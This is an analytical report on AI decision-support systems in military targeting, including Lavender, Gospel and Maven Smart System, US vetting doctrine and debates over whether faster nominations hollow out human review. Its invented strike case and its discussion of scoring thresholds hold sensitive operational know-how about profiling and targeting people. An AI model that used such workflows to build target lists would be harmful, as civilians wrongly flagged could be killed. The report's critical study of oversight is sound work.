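# Machine-made target profiles and network maps: their effect on the speed and review of intelligence analysis

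## What target profiles, network maps and human review are

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police have long kept files on the people and places they might act against. Software now compiles many of those files. A target profile is a record or score that software produces to estimate how likely a person or place is to be a legitimate target. A network map is a graph whose nodes are people, phones or places and whose links represent recorded contacts or shared traits. Human review is all the checking that people do after someone proposes a target and before a force acts on it, whether by strike, arrest or refusal of entry at a border.

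Software that makes target profiles and network maps is a decision support system. It gathers data and makes recommendations, while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that experts built by hand. Current systems learn patterns from large bodies of data. Network maps began as link charts that analysts drew on paper, starting with a suspect and adding acquaintances as evidence came in. Now software often scores everyone in a data set first, and analysts start from the top of the list. Responsible Statecraft reported that Lavender, an Israeli military system, gave every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. The Israeli military said that the magazine that broke the story had exaggerated the tool's role.

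Decision support leaves the formal decision to a human, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human input. The distinction matters in law because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, concerns weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's attempt to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. One analyst quoted in the article thought that would be a "big change".

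### From raw data to a strike: an invented case

The case below is fictional, but its steps follow US military procedure as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Details may have changed since. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is still the latest public one.

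An armed group fires rockets from farmland in a district of 200,000 adults. The army fighting it has call records (which phone contacted which, when and for how long), location records from the same phones, and drone and satellite images. It also has the phone number of one man who commands a rocket team.

An analyst enters that number and follows its contacts outward, a method called contact chaining in which each step is a hop. If the commander's phone contacted 40 others in three months, and each of those contacted 40 more, two hops take in up to 1,640 phones. Software then adds places to the map, linking two phones that are at the same address most nights, or a phone and a barn where an image model has detected a launch rail. Analysts used to join this data themselves, across systems that did not share data formats. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from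 the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an interview with Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven. He recalled spending 97 percent of the time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. That is an insider's rough estimate and he had a programme to defend, but at this stage the software mainly replaces the kind of work he describes.

Next, a model compares every phone's record with the records of known members and gives its owner a score from 0 to 100. One delivery driver, who has phoned the rocket commander's cousin, changed his number twice and stopped at the barn on nine evenings, scores 86. The army's threshold for treating someone as a target is 80, and 500 people score above it.

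Suppose that 200 people in the district really belong to the group, and that 150 of them score above 80. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population that the army screens, is then one in a thousand. The precision, the share of flagged people who really are targets, is 150 out of 500, or 30 percent. The other 350 are false positives, people flagged wrongly, and the system misses 50 real members. Raising the threshold usually reduces the false positives but misses more real members. Andersin (2025) describes the same trade-off for facial recognition, which also returns a probability rather than a yes or no, in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*. At this stage the machine mostly does work that analysts never did, since no staff could read 200,000 files.

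Somebody must now nominate the driver as a target. In the US system any combatant command, service or agency can make a nomination, and software can supply the name. Analysts then build an electronic folder with his identity, his location, the sources and the expected effect of acting against him. The folder must also state what he does for the enemy, because the US defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target more broadly, as any area, object or person against which a force can use a capability to create an effect, and the US entered a reservation to it. Language models may take over some of the drafting. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise them for briefings and reports. The command then runs a separate quality check and either passes the folder on or returns it with reasons.

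In the next step, vetting, people check the intelligence behind this one nomination. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Each judges from its own discipline whether the folder describes the target accurately, then votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. In the driver's case, the National Security Agency might confirm the calls, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency might notice that his van visits eleven other farms on the same weekly round.

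The Joint Chiefs of Staff publish a sample review record for a fictional shipping company that moves arms. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur. The imagery agency also concurs, but notes that an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic is a recreation area and that the folder lacks a statement on collateral damage. The signals agency abstains. The target passes review, and the people who later estimate the harm to bystanders know about the recreation area, which they would otherwise have missed.

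Agencies have ten working days to answer a routine vetting request, which should cover about 20 targets. For an expedited request, which the command must justify, the limit is 48 hours. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it because this could significantly raise the risk to operations. They also warned in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies, a warning that Aftergood (2016) highlighted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* when the manual became public. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs described vetting as optional and reserved it for targets that have a high risk of being wrongly described or of having both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies. The agencies' answers do not limit the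 commander's authority to strike.

A military lawyer then advises whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack on the driver. Next, an authorised senior officer decides whether he goes on the target list, on a restricted list with conditions, or on neither. The joint force commander has final responsibility. US doctrine calls this legal review and approval "validation", but this report uses the word to mean testing a system's outputs against known answers across many cases. Vetting the driver's folder helps to settle whether he is a fighter, whereas validating the model would mean running it on, say, a thousand people whose status investigators already know and counting its errors.

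In the invented case, the officer approves an attack on the driver, but only while the driver is alone on the road. Staff rank him against other targets, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people nearby. Software can do much of the ranking and matching, although the 2018 doctrine forbids staff to use a numerical process alone to decide on a strike that may kill civilians. A drone finds the van and a crew fires. Analysts then complete the folder's assessment section, which has headings for physical damage, collateral damage, loss of function, weapon performance and whether to attack again, but no separate heading for whether the driver was a fighter.

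US forces handle targets that planners did not schedule through a faster process called dynamic targeting, which normally runs within the current 24-hour period. Policing and border control follow a similar sequence, with a supervisor, a judge or a border officer in place of the military commander.

### Four tasks that machines do

The driver's case involved several machine tasks, which fail in different ways. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. For example, facial recognition may misjudge people because of how they look, while software that transcribes intercepted speech may mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one.

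Detecting objects in images is the task a person can check most directly. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, image models draw a yellow box around a possible vehicle or weapon, and the analyst can look at the same picture. Demand for these models comes from the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

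Buildings are harder for a system to identify as targets, because a house usually becomes a target through its use, which a picture of the roof may not show. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Israeli military's Gospel as a system that lists buildings and other structures for attack. Scoring people, as Lavender does, relies even less on anything visible. Members of an armed group leave traces in their calls, contacts and movements, but so do their relatives, trading partners and neighbours, and a reviewer may have no single record to check the score against.

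Targets already on file are ranked only after somebody has approved them. Andersin describes Fire Factory, another Israeli system, which takes approved targets, calculates munition loads, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Such a system can work perfectly and still send an aircraft to the wrong house if an error entered the file months earlier. A force that strikes hundreds of targets in a day may be working quickly through old files, so the count alone does not show how fast it found new targets.

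Many products do more than one of these tasks, and location tracking is often used alongside them. Where's Daddy?, for instance, reportedly alerts soldiers when a man the military has already marked returns home. The damage from an error also depends on where the output goes. Wood and colleagues observe that the same mistake matters more in a system that nominates targets than in one that processes intelligence, because nomination is closer to a strike.

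### Throughput, scope and review quality

Such software changes throughput, which is the number of targets a force produces per hour or per analyst, and scope, which is the number of people or places it considers. In the invented district, contact chaining over two hops had a scope of at most 1,640 phones, while scoring covered 200,000 people. Scope can grow without any analyst working faster. When it does, the base rate usually falls, because the added people are mostly ordinary residents.

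Nominating targets faster puts more pressure on every later stage. If the army sent its 500 nominations through US-style vetting in consecutive batches of 20, and each batch took the full ten days, the agencies would need 250 working days, about a year. They could vet several batches at once, but the Joint Chiefs set the limits because vetting capacity is scarce. The alternatives are to vet fewer targets or spend less time on each.

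Whether that makes the check worse depends on the quality of review, which takes four measures to assess. Two of them are the share of wrong nominations that reviewers stop and the share of right ones that they keep. Both are needed, because a reviewer could stop every error by rejecting everybody or keep every real target by approving everybody. If careful reviewers stop 280 of the army's 350 false positives and keep 135 of its 150 real members, 66 percent of the 205 people left on the list are real targets, up from 30 percent. If hurried reviewers keep all 150 real members but stop only 70 of the false positives, 35 percent of the 430 people left are real targets, so the check has added very little even though a human looked at every name.

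Automation bias and algorithm aversion affect these shares in opposite ways. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, when one could have known better. It lets false positives through. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it, and that this can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice, which discards real targets. Automation bias can also do harm that neither share measures. For example, the 50 members who scored below 80 never became nominations, so nobody reviewed them.

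The third measure, time per case, is easy to record but can be misleading. A reviewer who spends an hour on a folder may still miss an error, but one who spends twenty seconds cannot have read much of the folder. The ten-day limit in US vetting is a deadline for an answer, so it does not show how many hours an agency spends on a case.

The last measure is whether the reviewer sees evidence that the machine did not use. The calls, the changed numbers and the nine visits to the barn in the driver's file will fit his score, because they produced it. His weekly delivery round is new information and could change the analyst's mind. The US voting rules partly reflect this by requiring an agency with no reporting of its own on a target to abstain and state why. A folder with one concurrence and three abstentions has therefore had much less independent checking than one with four concurrences, even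 though neither drew an objection.

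## Three views of what speed does to human review

Most people who argue about machine-made target profiles accept that software speeds up intelligence gathering and that a human still formally approves each target. They disagree about how much that approval is worth once nominations arrive faster. Commanders and software companies mostly think that machines take over clerical work and leave decision-makers better informed. Many international lawyers and human rights groups think that reviewers cannot keep up, so approval becomes a formality. Several defence researchers and former officials think speed matters less than the choices around it, such as where a force sets its threshold, how old its records are and how many reviewers it employs.

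### Machines gather, people judge

On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and its operations in the Middle East, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opened a report on decision support systems with a passage containing that quotation. In the longer version that DefenseScoop published, Cooper said that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

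The reasoning starts from Cukor's recollection that analysts used to spend nearly all their time assembling data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to work across eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Once software connects those systems, an analyst has more evidence and more time to weigh it. The analyst's judgment should then be at least as good as before, even though the whole process is faster.

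CSIS concludes that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this mainly on the interface, which lets users check the labels that image models attach to objects. Palantir, which builds the system, promises in documents that CSIS read that the shared display will give decision-makers "real-time understanding". CSIS does not show how often users check the labels or how many mistakes they catch. The labels also come from object detection, the task that people can most easily check by eye.

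The Israeli military argues in more detail, because its critics accuse it of letting machines pick targets. The IDF (2024) describes Gospel and Lavender as aids that direct an analyst to relevant intelligence that other analysts have already gathered and assessed. Under its procedures, a trained analyst must independently examine the basis of a suggestion from Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then assesses the strike individually and decides whether to carry it out. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is.

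This argument does not depend on the tools being accurate, since people at later stages should catch the errors. A legal defence of the process in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, uses the same reasoning. It places the software in the early, intelligence-gathering stage and relies on legal advisers to then check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. The IDF goes further and says that the tools reduce errors. It told the Washington Post that they had "minimised collateral damage".

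Defenders of the software can also point to errors people made on their own. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the reading and, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

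On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the people watching mistook the water containers in his car for explosives. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns.

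The two cases support the argument to different degrees. The people watching Ahmadi had hours of video, but they did not know that a building he visited was the aid organisation's office. Software that linked the address to its occupant might have alerted them in time. On the Vincennes, the right information was already in the system, but the crew did not use it. Better information therefore helps only if reviewers let it change their minds. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, makes a similar demand of commanders. Task & Purpose reports that he distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which requires more than signing an approval.

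This argument depends on commanders spending the saved time on judgment. They could instead cut staff, or strike more targets with the same staff. CSET studied two other military processes, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, and expects decision support to make them run "faster, more flexibly, and with less manpower" without losing quality. If a command uses the gain to shrink its team, the people who remain may have no more time for each decision than before. Cooper's case would be hard to defend if records showed that, after the software arrived, reviewers spent fewer minutes on each target, saw no additional evidence and stopped a smaller share of wrong nominations.

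### Volume turns review into a formality

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that AI targeting software leaves less time for each decision and, by suggesting thousands of targets, increases the number of decisions. They say it also combines information in one smooth display, often in ordinary language, which hides the source of each piece and encourages people to trust it. In their view, humans stay in the process but spend their time "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence". Kahn and colleagues, who disagree with much of this, count Dorsey and Marta Bo, a co-author of hers on other work, among the scholars who fear that operators will become passive recipients of what the software produces.

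Woodcock and Dorsey also defend some of the delays that the software removes. A call to another desk to ask for a second source takes time, but the person who answers may know that the building changed hands last year. They call such delays friction and think it gives people room for doubt and legal assessment. They also argue that a machine that makes fewer errors than a human is not necessarily an improvement, because the comparison leaves out how the two work together. A tired officer who defers to a display may pass errors that the same officer would have noticed when working from the original reports.

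Other critics apply this reasoning to policy and to testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support has attracted little policy scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recommends testing the model together with its operators, command structure and working pace, because a model that does well on a fixed test may behave very differently when people must handle thousands of outputs in seconds.

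Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, reviewers there have to catch more errors in less time. In November 2024 a UN special committee that investigates Israeli practices in the occupied territories criticised the military's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight.

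In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott estimates how long military lawyers could have spent reviewing each Israeli target in October 2023. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. An Israeli academic had estimated that at most 50 military lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other duties and people who had not yet reported, Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were working on targets at any moment. If a lawyer had reviewed every target, each of the ten would have had about 17 minutes per target without a break. Elliott finds diligent review at that pace implausible. The estimate depends on the guess of ten lawyers, and it counts strikes, some of them on targets that had been on file for years.

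Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to look at every folder. He had reviewed thousands of them in the armed forces and preferred commanders who knew the rules well enough to bring him only the doubtful cases. His objection makes the number of lawyers weaker evidence of the quality of review. But Cox also recalled several times when his questions about a folder had prevented a strike that would have killed civilians, and he called checking every folder the best practice when feasible. His experience suggests that careful review catches errors and that a force loses a safeguard if it drops such review at high tempo.

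Elliott suggests that the Israeli military and its critics may both be telling the truth, since the military describes how the process should work and the critics describe what staff did in the first weeks of a war. If so, written procedures are weak evidence for either side. The critics assume that review capacity does not grow as fast as the number of nominations, and that people under this pressure approve more of what they see. Evidence against them would be a command whose output had multiplied but whose reviewers still stopped as many planted errors in a blind test as before.

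### The duty to verify

The lawyers among these critics say that mass approval is illegal as well as careless. The main rule, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is likely also part of customary law, which would bind them in wars against other states and armed groups.

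The argument depends on what "feasible" means. Wolf reports that it is usually read as practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. He considers a precaution feasible when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, though he does not require an exact balance between them. The time that review takes is one such disadvantage. If reviewers spend an hour on each folder instead of ten minutes, the same staff handle a sixth as many, and a rocket team may stay in action longer. A commander may lawfully take this into account, but no military disadvantage could excuse a deliberate attack on a civilian house.

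The duty therefore sets no minimum review time, and the critics have to argue from circumstances. They argue that an officer who approves a name without looking at the evidence has verified nothing, and that more checking was usually possible because the force could have assigned more reviewers or accepted fewer nominations. In their view, the force was then partly responsible for the shortage of time and cannot use it to show that checking was not feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey add that the standard may drift, because judges and commanders ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and approval in a few seconds may start to look reasonable if it becomes normal. Woodcock and Dorsey also stress that a commander who knew, or should have known, that a record was out of date has a much weaker defence than one misled by a good record.

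The strength of this argument depends on when the strike takes place. In the first hours after a surprise attack, a force may have no spare reviewers and strong reasons to hurry. Months later, the number of reviewers and the daily quota of targets are policy choices, and it is harder to claim that nothing more was feasible.

Wolf also widens the duty to cover deciding which classes of people a force may attack, choosing a method for recognising them and the features it uses, classifying each person, and later finding that person. Careful work at one stage does not excuse carelessness at another. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified it as a different building. A force could therefore meet part of its duty before any reviewer opens a folder, for instance by dropping a feature that taxi drivers share with couriers.

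The duty can even be a reason to use the software. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia. The committee said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. If a program can show that a suspected command post is now a clinic, a commander who does not use it may be in breach of that duty.

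### Justifications for mass attack

A more radical criticism, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, is that such systems supply justifications for mass attack and would do so even if they were free of error. The criticism does not depend on hurry either.

Accuracy may matter less than it seems because a force measures it against its own criteria. A force that respects the law of war needs a reason for each attack, and compiling reasons by hand is slow, which limits how many attacks it can justify. Software that gives everyone in a district a score and a supporting record removes much of this limit. Elliott imagines a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to anyone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, and writes that killing someone on that output alone would be criminal. Yet the model could find every such man without a mistake, and a reviewer who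 only compared each file with the criteria would approve every file.

Downey (2025) makes a related argument in *The alibi of AI*, that automatic target recognition software both feeds predictions of constant threat and excuses the governments that wage war based on them. *Deciding with AI Systems*, a legal commentary published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, raises a similar concern that a body of law meant for protection is now used to justify destruction, most recently through decision-support systems.

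If these critics are right, accuracy tests and experiments on reviewers cannot settle the matter, because a perfect model and an attentive reviewer could still carry out an indefensible policy. A weakness in their claim is that air forces bombed whole cities in the Second World War without files on their residents, so a government that wants to attack on a mass scale may not need software. To show that the files matter, the critics would have to find commanders who attacked more people because the files existed, or lawyers who accepted strikes they would otherwise have stopped. A force that received such a system and then narrowed its criteria, or refused many nominations that met them, would count against the claim.

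### Thresholds, data and staffing decide

Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, rejects the focus on machines. When things go wrong, he said, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules" (The National, 2024). He also warned against jumping to conclusions about Gaza, since the Israeli military had not given outsiders independent access to its system.

In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that such rules enter through the threshold, since a low one can make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate" even if the model stays the same. Sylvia wants staff to confirm an identification through another kind of intelligence unless the model rates it as nearly certain, and preferably even then. He also wants them to feed the results of each strike back into the model, because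 a model that is never corrected will repeat its mistakes. He saw no sign that the Israeli military was trying to do this.

Sylvia agrees with the critics about many of the facts. He thinks the Israeli military used its tools to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, and he suspects that fatigue, automation bias and pressure for numbers all shortened the checks. But unlike the critics, he concludes that failures of accuracy "must be blamed solely on human choices".

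Kahn and colleagues reach a similar position from research on behaviour. They call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue", and they think operators who blindly follow a machine are making a human error unless their procedures tell them to do so. They discuss Lavender only in passing, but they doubt the early reports that operators had just seconds to decide, and they attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They are somewhat hopeful about training because West Point cadets in their experiment were less prone to automation bias than comparable civilians. However, a better model may need more alert reviewers, because a 2016 review they cite, by Lyell and Coiera, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

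CSET found that the main obstacle to useful decision support in the two processes it studied was poor access to data, much of which sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Old records can do more damage than inaccessible ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials attributed the American strike on a school in Minab to human analysts who had missed changes to the site. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that the intelligence was old but say the software turned it into a strike faster and left less chance to correct it.

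In the invented district from the previous section, the army has 500 nominations and, say, ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day. If the commander wants an answer by evening, each folder gets just under ten minutes. Spending an hour on each folder would require 63 reviewers to finish the same day, or a little over six days with the original ten. A higher threshold that cut the list to 150 names would allow 32 minutes per folder on the same day, but it would miss more real members. The commander's decisions alone change the time for review, since the software produces the same scores in every case.

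The claim that humans are always to blame is true but explains very little, since people also decide to buy the software and to go faster. It is useful only if it means that commanders can keep thresholds high, files current and reviewers numerous while the pace rises. There are reasons to doubt that they can. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Sylvia himself says that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told Albergotti that the balance between humans and machines would be crucial in future training, and he also warned of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". A direct test would compare two units with the same threshold, equally current files and the same minutes per folder, one of which handled ten times as many folders. If the busier unit's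 reviewers stopped a smaller share of errors, the higher volume would be causing harm that good policy on those points had not prevented.

### Where the disagreement lies

The three views differ on how the time that software saves will be used. Cooper and CSIS expect much of it to go into judgment, while Woodcock and Dorsey expect it to go into more targets. Sylvia and Omand would expect its use to depend on commanders' orders. Totals such as strikes per day don't show which view is right, because a force can reach the same total with many reviewers or with few. It would help to know how many people check targets and how many minutes they spend on each.

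The accuracy of the outputs is a separate dispute. The IDF says that its tools reduce errors, while Human Rights Watch says that the data behind them are faulty. Both the error rate and the total number of errors matter. A system with half the analysts' error rate that produces ten times as many nominations will produce five times as many wrong ones. Sylvia would add that the error rate depends on the threshold.

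Reviewers might still remove those errors. The IDF's procedures assume that they do, while Woodcock and Dorsey think that automation bias and lack of time will often stop them. Kahn and colleagues think that trained people do better than untrained ones. Researchers can test this by giving people a machine's advice, some of it wrong, and recording which advice they accept. However, volunteers in such a test do not face the fatigue or fear of war.

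The hardest point to test is whether a force can protect its review when commanders want more targets. Cooper's assurance that a human makes the final decision does not settle it, because that is true whether reviewers spend an hour or ten seconds on each folder. Kahn and colleagues trust training and procedure. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the pace will change what officers regard as a proper check. The most useful evidence would come from forces that set a minimum review time or a fixed number of reviewers and then came under pressure to produce more targets, whether they kept to the rule or dropped it.

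## How much faster target identification has become

Whether commanders use the saved time for judgment depends partly on how much time the software saves and at which step. The most detailed public figures are for the Maven Smart System, so it helps to know what that system does between a sensor detecting a target and a strike.

### How Maven Smart System works

The name Maven refers to several things. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for spotting objects in drone video. NGA Maven is the set of image models that came out of that programme and are run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, where soldiers and analysts see the models' detections next to other intelligence. Officials sometimes credit NGA Maven and Maven Smart System together, as NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, did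 in a 2025 speech covered by Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). In October 2026, the Marine Corps extended access to Maven Smart System from selected units to every command, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

The process starts with data fusion, which puts feeds from different sensors on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst who notices a truck in a satellite picture can check drone video or intercepted signals from the same area without opening another system.

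Image models then label objects, a step that a targeting officer describes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of the Army corps that did most to develop the platform for targeting. When a satellite passes over, the models search the whole image for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Their detections appear in real time on the screens of the imagery analysts and the artillery's intelligence officer. People accept or reject the detections, and those decisions help improve the models. An analyst who hurriedly accepts a wrong detection may therefore both pass the error towards a strike and feed it back into the model.

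Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, has described how quick this step can become. In her account, relayed in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), an Army targeter who began as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the software had flagged each object.

Staff then compare an accepted detection with documents the commander approved in advance. These set out which types of target matter most, how good a sighting must be, and how to attack each type. This check is much lighter than interagency vetting of a folder, and it suits a rocket launcher in a field better than a person, such as the delivery driver in the invented case.

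Staff prioritize confirmed detections in a tool named Target Workbench. The platform ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack them, using time to strike, distance and fuel. A user chooses one, sends the order and watches the result through the same feeds.

Language models joined the platform after November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. According to CSIS, Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own data, and Maven Logic lets people build functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, said language models can also take in thousands of image detections and find patterns in them over time. Manson explains in *Inside the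 Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models shorten the steps between a detection and a decision, but do not pick out the objects in images. The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told its vendors to remove Claude, so speed gains that depended on Claude may change with its replacement.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the platform's developers placed humans at six points in their decision cycle. The software replaces them at three of those points, and at a fourth the human only supervises. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, before the language models arrived.

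### What the speed figures count

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its methods in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in late 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes them as rehearsals of the full process, from finding a possible target to firing at it. They start as simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* recounts that in the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open on a North Carolina base, and a Marine missile system hit it. The main speed figures come from these sources, a February 2024 Bloomberg feature on Maven excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024), and a few others.

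| Reported change | What it counts | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five hours, cut to one | Identifying a target and choosing a response | Scarlet Dragon, October 2021 | Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 743 minutes, cut to under one | Passing a target's data to the firing unit | Scarlet Dragon, 2020 against 2024 | Brigadier General John Cogbill, in Army Times |
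| Days, cut to minutes | A target's path from identification to attack | 18th Airborne Corps in general | The targeting officer, for the Field Artillery Association |
| Hours, cut to minutes | Sensing to engagement, in one targeting cell | An unnamed exercise, by May 2025 | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense |
| Some 2,000 staff, cut to about 20 | People needed to match a 2003 cell's performance | Scarlet Dragon, 2023–24 | Probasco |
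| 30 targets an hour, raised to 80 | Targets that one officer signs off | The officer's own account | Bloomberg's 2024 feature |
| Tenfold, then another fivefold | "Targeting speed" with image models, then with language models | Not stated | An anonymous NGA official, in CSIS |
| 1,000 targets a day, raised to 5,000 | Targets the platform can process, before and after language models | Not stated | Manson, in GZERO Media |
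| Hours or days, cut to seconds | Unnamed "processes" | War with Iran, March 2026 | Admiral Cooper, in CSET |

Some of these results come from exercises, namely Scarlet Dragon and Whitworth's unnamed one, and the rest are statements by officers, officials or a reporter. Even the exercise results were made public in speeches and interviews, without the underlying timings. None of the results or statements includes a count of errors. O'Callaghan said that accuracy had improved too, but the magazine gives no number.

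The largest ratio in the table, more than 700 to one, is the least informative about analysis. Cogbill was describing the digital transfer of a target that the algorithm had already found. Removing a twelve-hour delay from that transfer is useful against a launcher that may drive away, but it does not mean that anyone identified or checked the target faster.

The most quoted comparison is between the 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon cell and the 2,000 in the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco was studying how the Army got the software built, and relied mainly on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors. She does not define the "performance" that the smaller team matched, which could mean targets per day or minutes per target. The headcounts may not be comparable either.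 She writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which could include support personnel. At least 21 companies helped develop the Army's version, and her team saw company engineers working beside the soldiers, so it is unclear who was counted in the 20. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the Scarlet Dragon cell fired at practice targets. CSIS, CSET and Army Times all take the comparison from her, so they are not independent evidence for it.

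The officer's figure comes closest to timing human approval. Eighty targets an hour allows 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes at 30 an hour, so approval is a little under three times as fast. The 75 seconds saved may have gone on looking up coordinates and switching screens, in which case the review lost nothing, but they may also have included a second look at the picture. Settling this would require a count of wrong approvals at each speed. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* puts object-recognition accuracy at about 60 percent for the system and 84 percent for human analysts, but these rates don't show how many of the officer's 80 approvals were wrong.

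Army leaders want a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At 80 decisions an hour each, 12.5 officers would have to work without a pause. If all 20 members of a Scarlet Dragon cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds from one person, with nobody free to check it. In June 2023 the corps practised for this goal by feeding its analysts thousands of detections to put them under stress. The Army Research Lab and NGA captured the results, mainly to improve the models. If some of those detections had known answers, the same records could show how accuracy changes with pace.

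Real operations have run far below that rate. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that while supporting Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, the corps used Maven to pass along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its record day. The record averages about 11 an hour over 24 hours. The rate in a real operation is limited by how many targets are present and how many of them the sensors find.

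### How far faster data gathering can go

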